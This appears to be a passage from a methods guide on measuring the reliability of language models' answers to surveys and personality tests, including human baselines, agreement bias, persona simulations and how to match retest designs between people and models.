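A model can score above 1. Suppose a person answers Yes to a question 90% of the time. Two of this person's answers will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model that always predicts Yes will be right 90% of the time and score 0.90/0.82 = 1.10. The score exceeds 1 because the person's randomness affects both answers in the retest, but only one of the two answers in the comparison with the model.

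Park and colleagues later repeated the simulation with Claude Opus 5.5 and 150 of the survey questions. Given the interviews and each person's other survey answers, the model matched 72.8% of participants' answers. Participants matched 79.5% of their own answers when retested, which gives the model a normalised score of 0.92. But a standard classifier trained on other participants' answers to the same questions matched 72.6%, so a high normalised score doesn't show that a system answers questions the way a person does.

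The simulations were also more consistent than the people they represented. When the researchers ran the simulations of 200 participants twice, the simulations repeated 95% of their survey answers, compared with 80% for the participants. Correlations between answers to different questions were 1.74 times as strong in the simulations as in the human data, and alpha on a personality test was 0.91, compared with 0.84. Jenke and King likewise found much less instability in 1,500 respondents simulated with Claude than in people.

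The model's purpose determines whether the extra consistency is a fault. A simulation should reproduce people's variability, so repeating 95% of answers is an error if people repeat 80%. An assistant that answers factual questions has no reason to change its answers as often as people do, so the human rate would be a poor target for it.

### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with any statement. The guide *Survey and Response Quality* lists this tendency, called *acquiescence* or agreement bias, among the response patterns that don't reflect the content of the questions. Someone who agrees with everything has perfect test-retest reliability. If agreeing raises the score on every question in a scale, agreement bias can also raise alpha, because people who tend to agree will score high on every question and people who tend to disagree will score low.

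Researchers reduce this problem by including contrary statements. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) did this with personality tests for models from 2023 and 2024. It collected 38 pairs of similar statements, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 contrary pairs, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models gave matching answers to similar statements more reliably than they gave opposite answers to contrary ones.

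A model could produce this pattern because it tends to agree, tends to disagree, or has trouble with contrary wording. For example, a model that agrees with everything passes every similar pair and fails every contrary one. The raw answers can separate these explanations. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), the answers to two exactly opposite statements should add up to 6. An average sum of 8 suggests a bias toward agreeing, and an average of 4 suggests a bias toward disagreeing. If the sums average 6 but individual pairs fall both above and below it, a general tendency to agree or disagree isn't the cause. This check only works before reverse scoring, which turns a 2 on a negatively worded statement into a 4.

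### Matching the human and model designs

When people are retested, the gap between the two questions should be long enough for them to forget their first answer but short enough that nothing has changed their opinion. Jenke and King dealt with this by repeating the question within one survey, after several similar questions. None of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier study with this design mentioned the repetition, though some may have noticed it.

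Separate model calls aren't affected by memory of earlier answers or by real changes in belief, provided that no memory feature links the calls and the company doesn't update the model between them. People retested after two weeks may remember some answers, which makes them look more consistent, and may have changed their minds about others, which makes them look less consistent. A two-week retest can therefore be either too strict or too lenient as a baseline for a model.

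Within one conversation, a model can also copy its earlier answers. When Sandhan and colleagues kept these answers in the conversation, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer under three orders of the options on 91% of items, up from 45% without them. When they then replaced every earlier answer with the neutral option, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose that option for every later statement, while the two GPT models still gave other answers to many items.

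Repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to a sample of people. Park and colleagues surveyed Claude Opus 5.5 in 200 runs without giving it any information about a person, and it answered 83% of the items the same way every time. Alpha and other measures that compare respondents need answers from many different models, or from simulated people if the claim is about simulations.

With a single model, a tester can calculate reliability across statements instead, but the result depends on how varied the statements are. If the noise variance is 0.05, reliability is 0.80 when the variance between statements is 0.20, and 0.50 when the variance between statements is also 0.05. Adding obvious truths and falsehoods would raise reliability without making the model's answers to the other statements any more consistent.

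| Human design | Matching model design | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The same question twice in one survey, with other questions in between | The same prompt in separate calls to one version of the model | Random variation |
| Two wordings for the same person, far enough apart that the person forgets the first | Two wordings in separate calls, with several runs of each | Sensitivity to wording, plus random variation |
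| Related questions in one interview, while the person remembers earlier answers | The same questions in one conversation | Consistency with earlier answers |
| The same survey months or years later | The same prompts for a later version of the model | Change over time, plus random variation |
| One test for many people | One test for many different models | How well the test distinguishes respondents |

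For a human baseline, the tester should give people the same questions and answer options as the model and score both the same way. Careless respondents would make the baseline too easy to beat. In Jenke and King's data, people who spent two seconds on a question changed their answer about half the time, as they would if they answered at random, while the rate levelled off at about 22% for those who spent ten seconds or more. The tester should therefore report how they treated very fast answers.

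The tester should also compare the model's agreement across wordings with its own agreement on repeated questions, and do the same for people. Suppose a model's answers differ in 15% of pairs with different wordings and 12% of pairs with the same wording, while people's differ in 26% and 23%. Rewording adds three percentage points of disagreement for both, so the model's advantage comes entirely from its lower random variation. Dividing the model's 85% agreement across wordings by people's 77% agreement on a repeated question gives 1.10, which makes the model seem less affected by rewording than people are.
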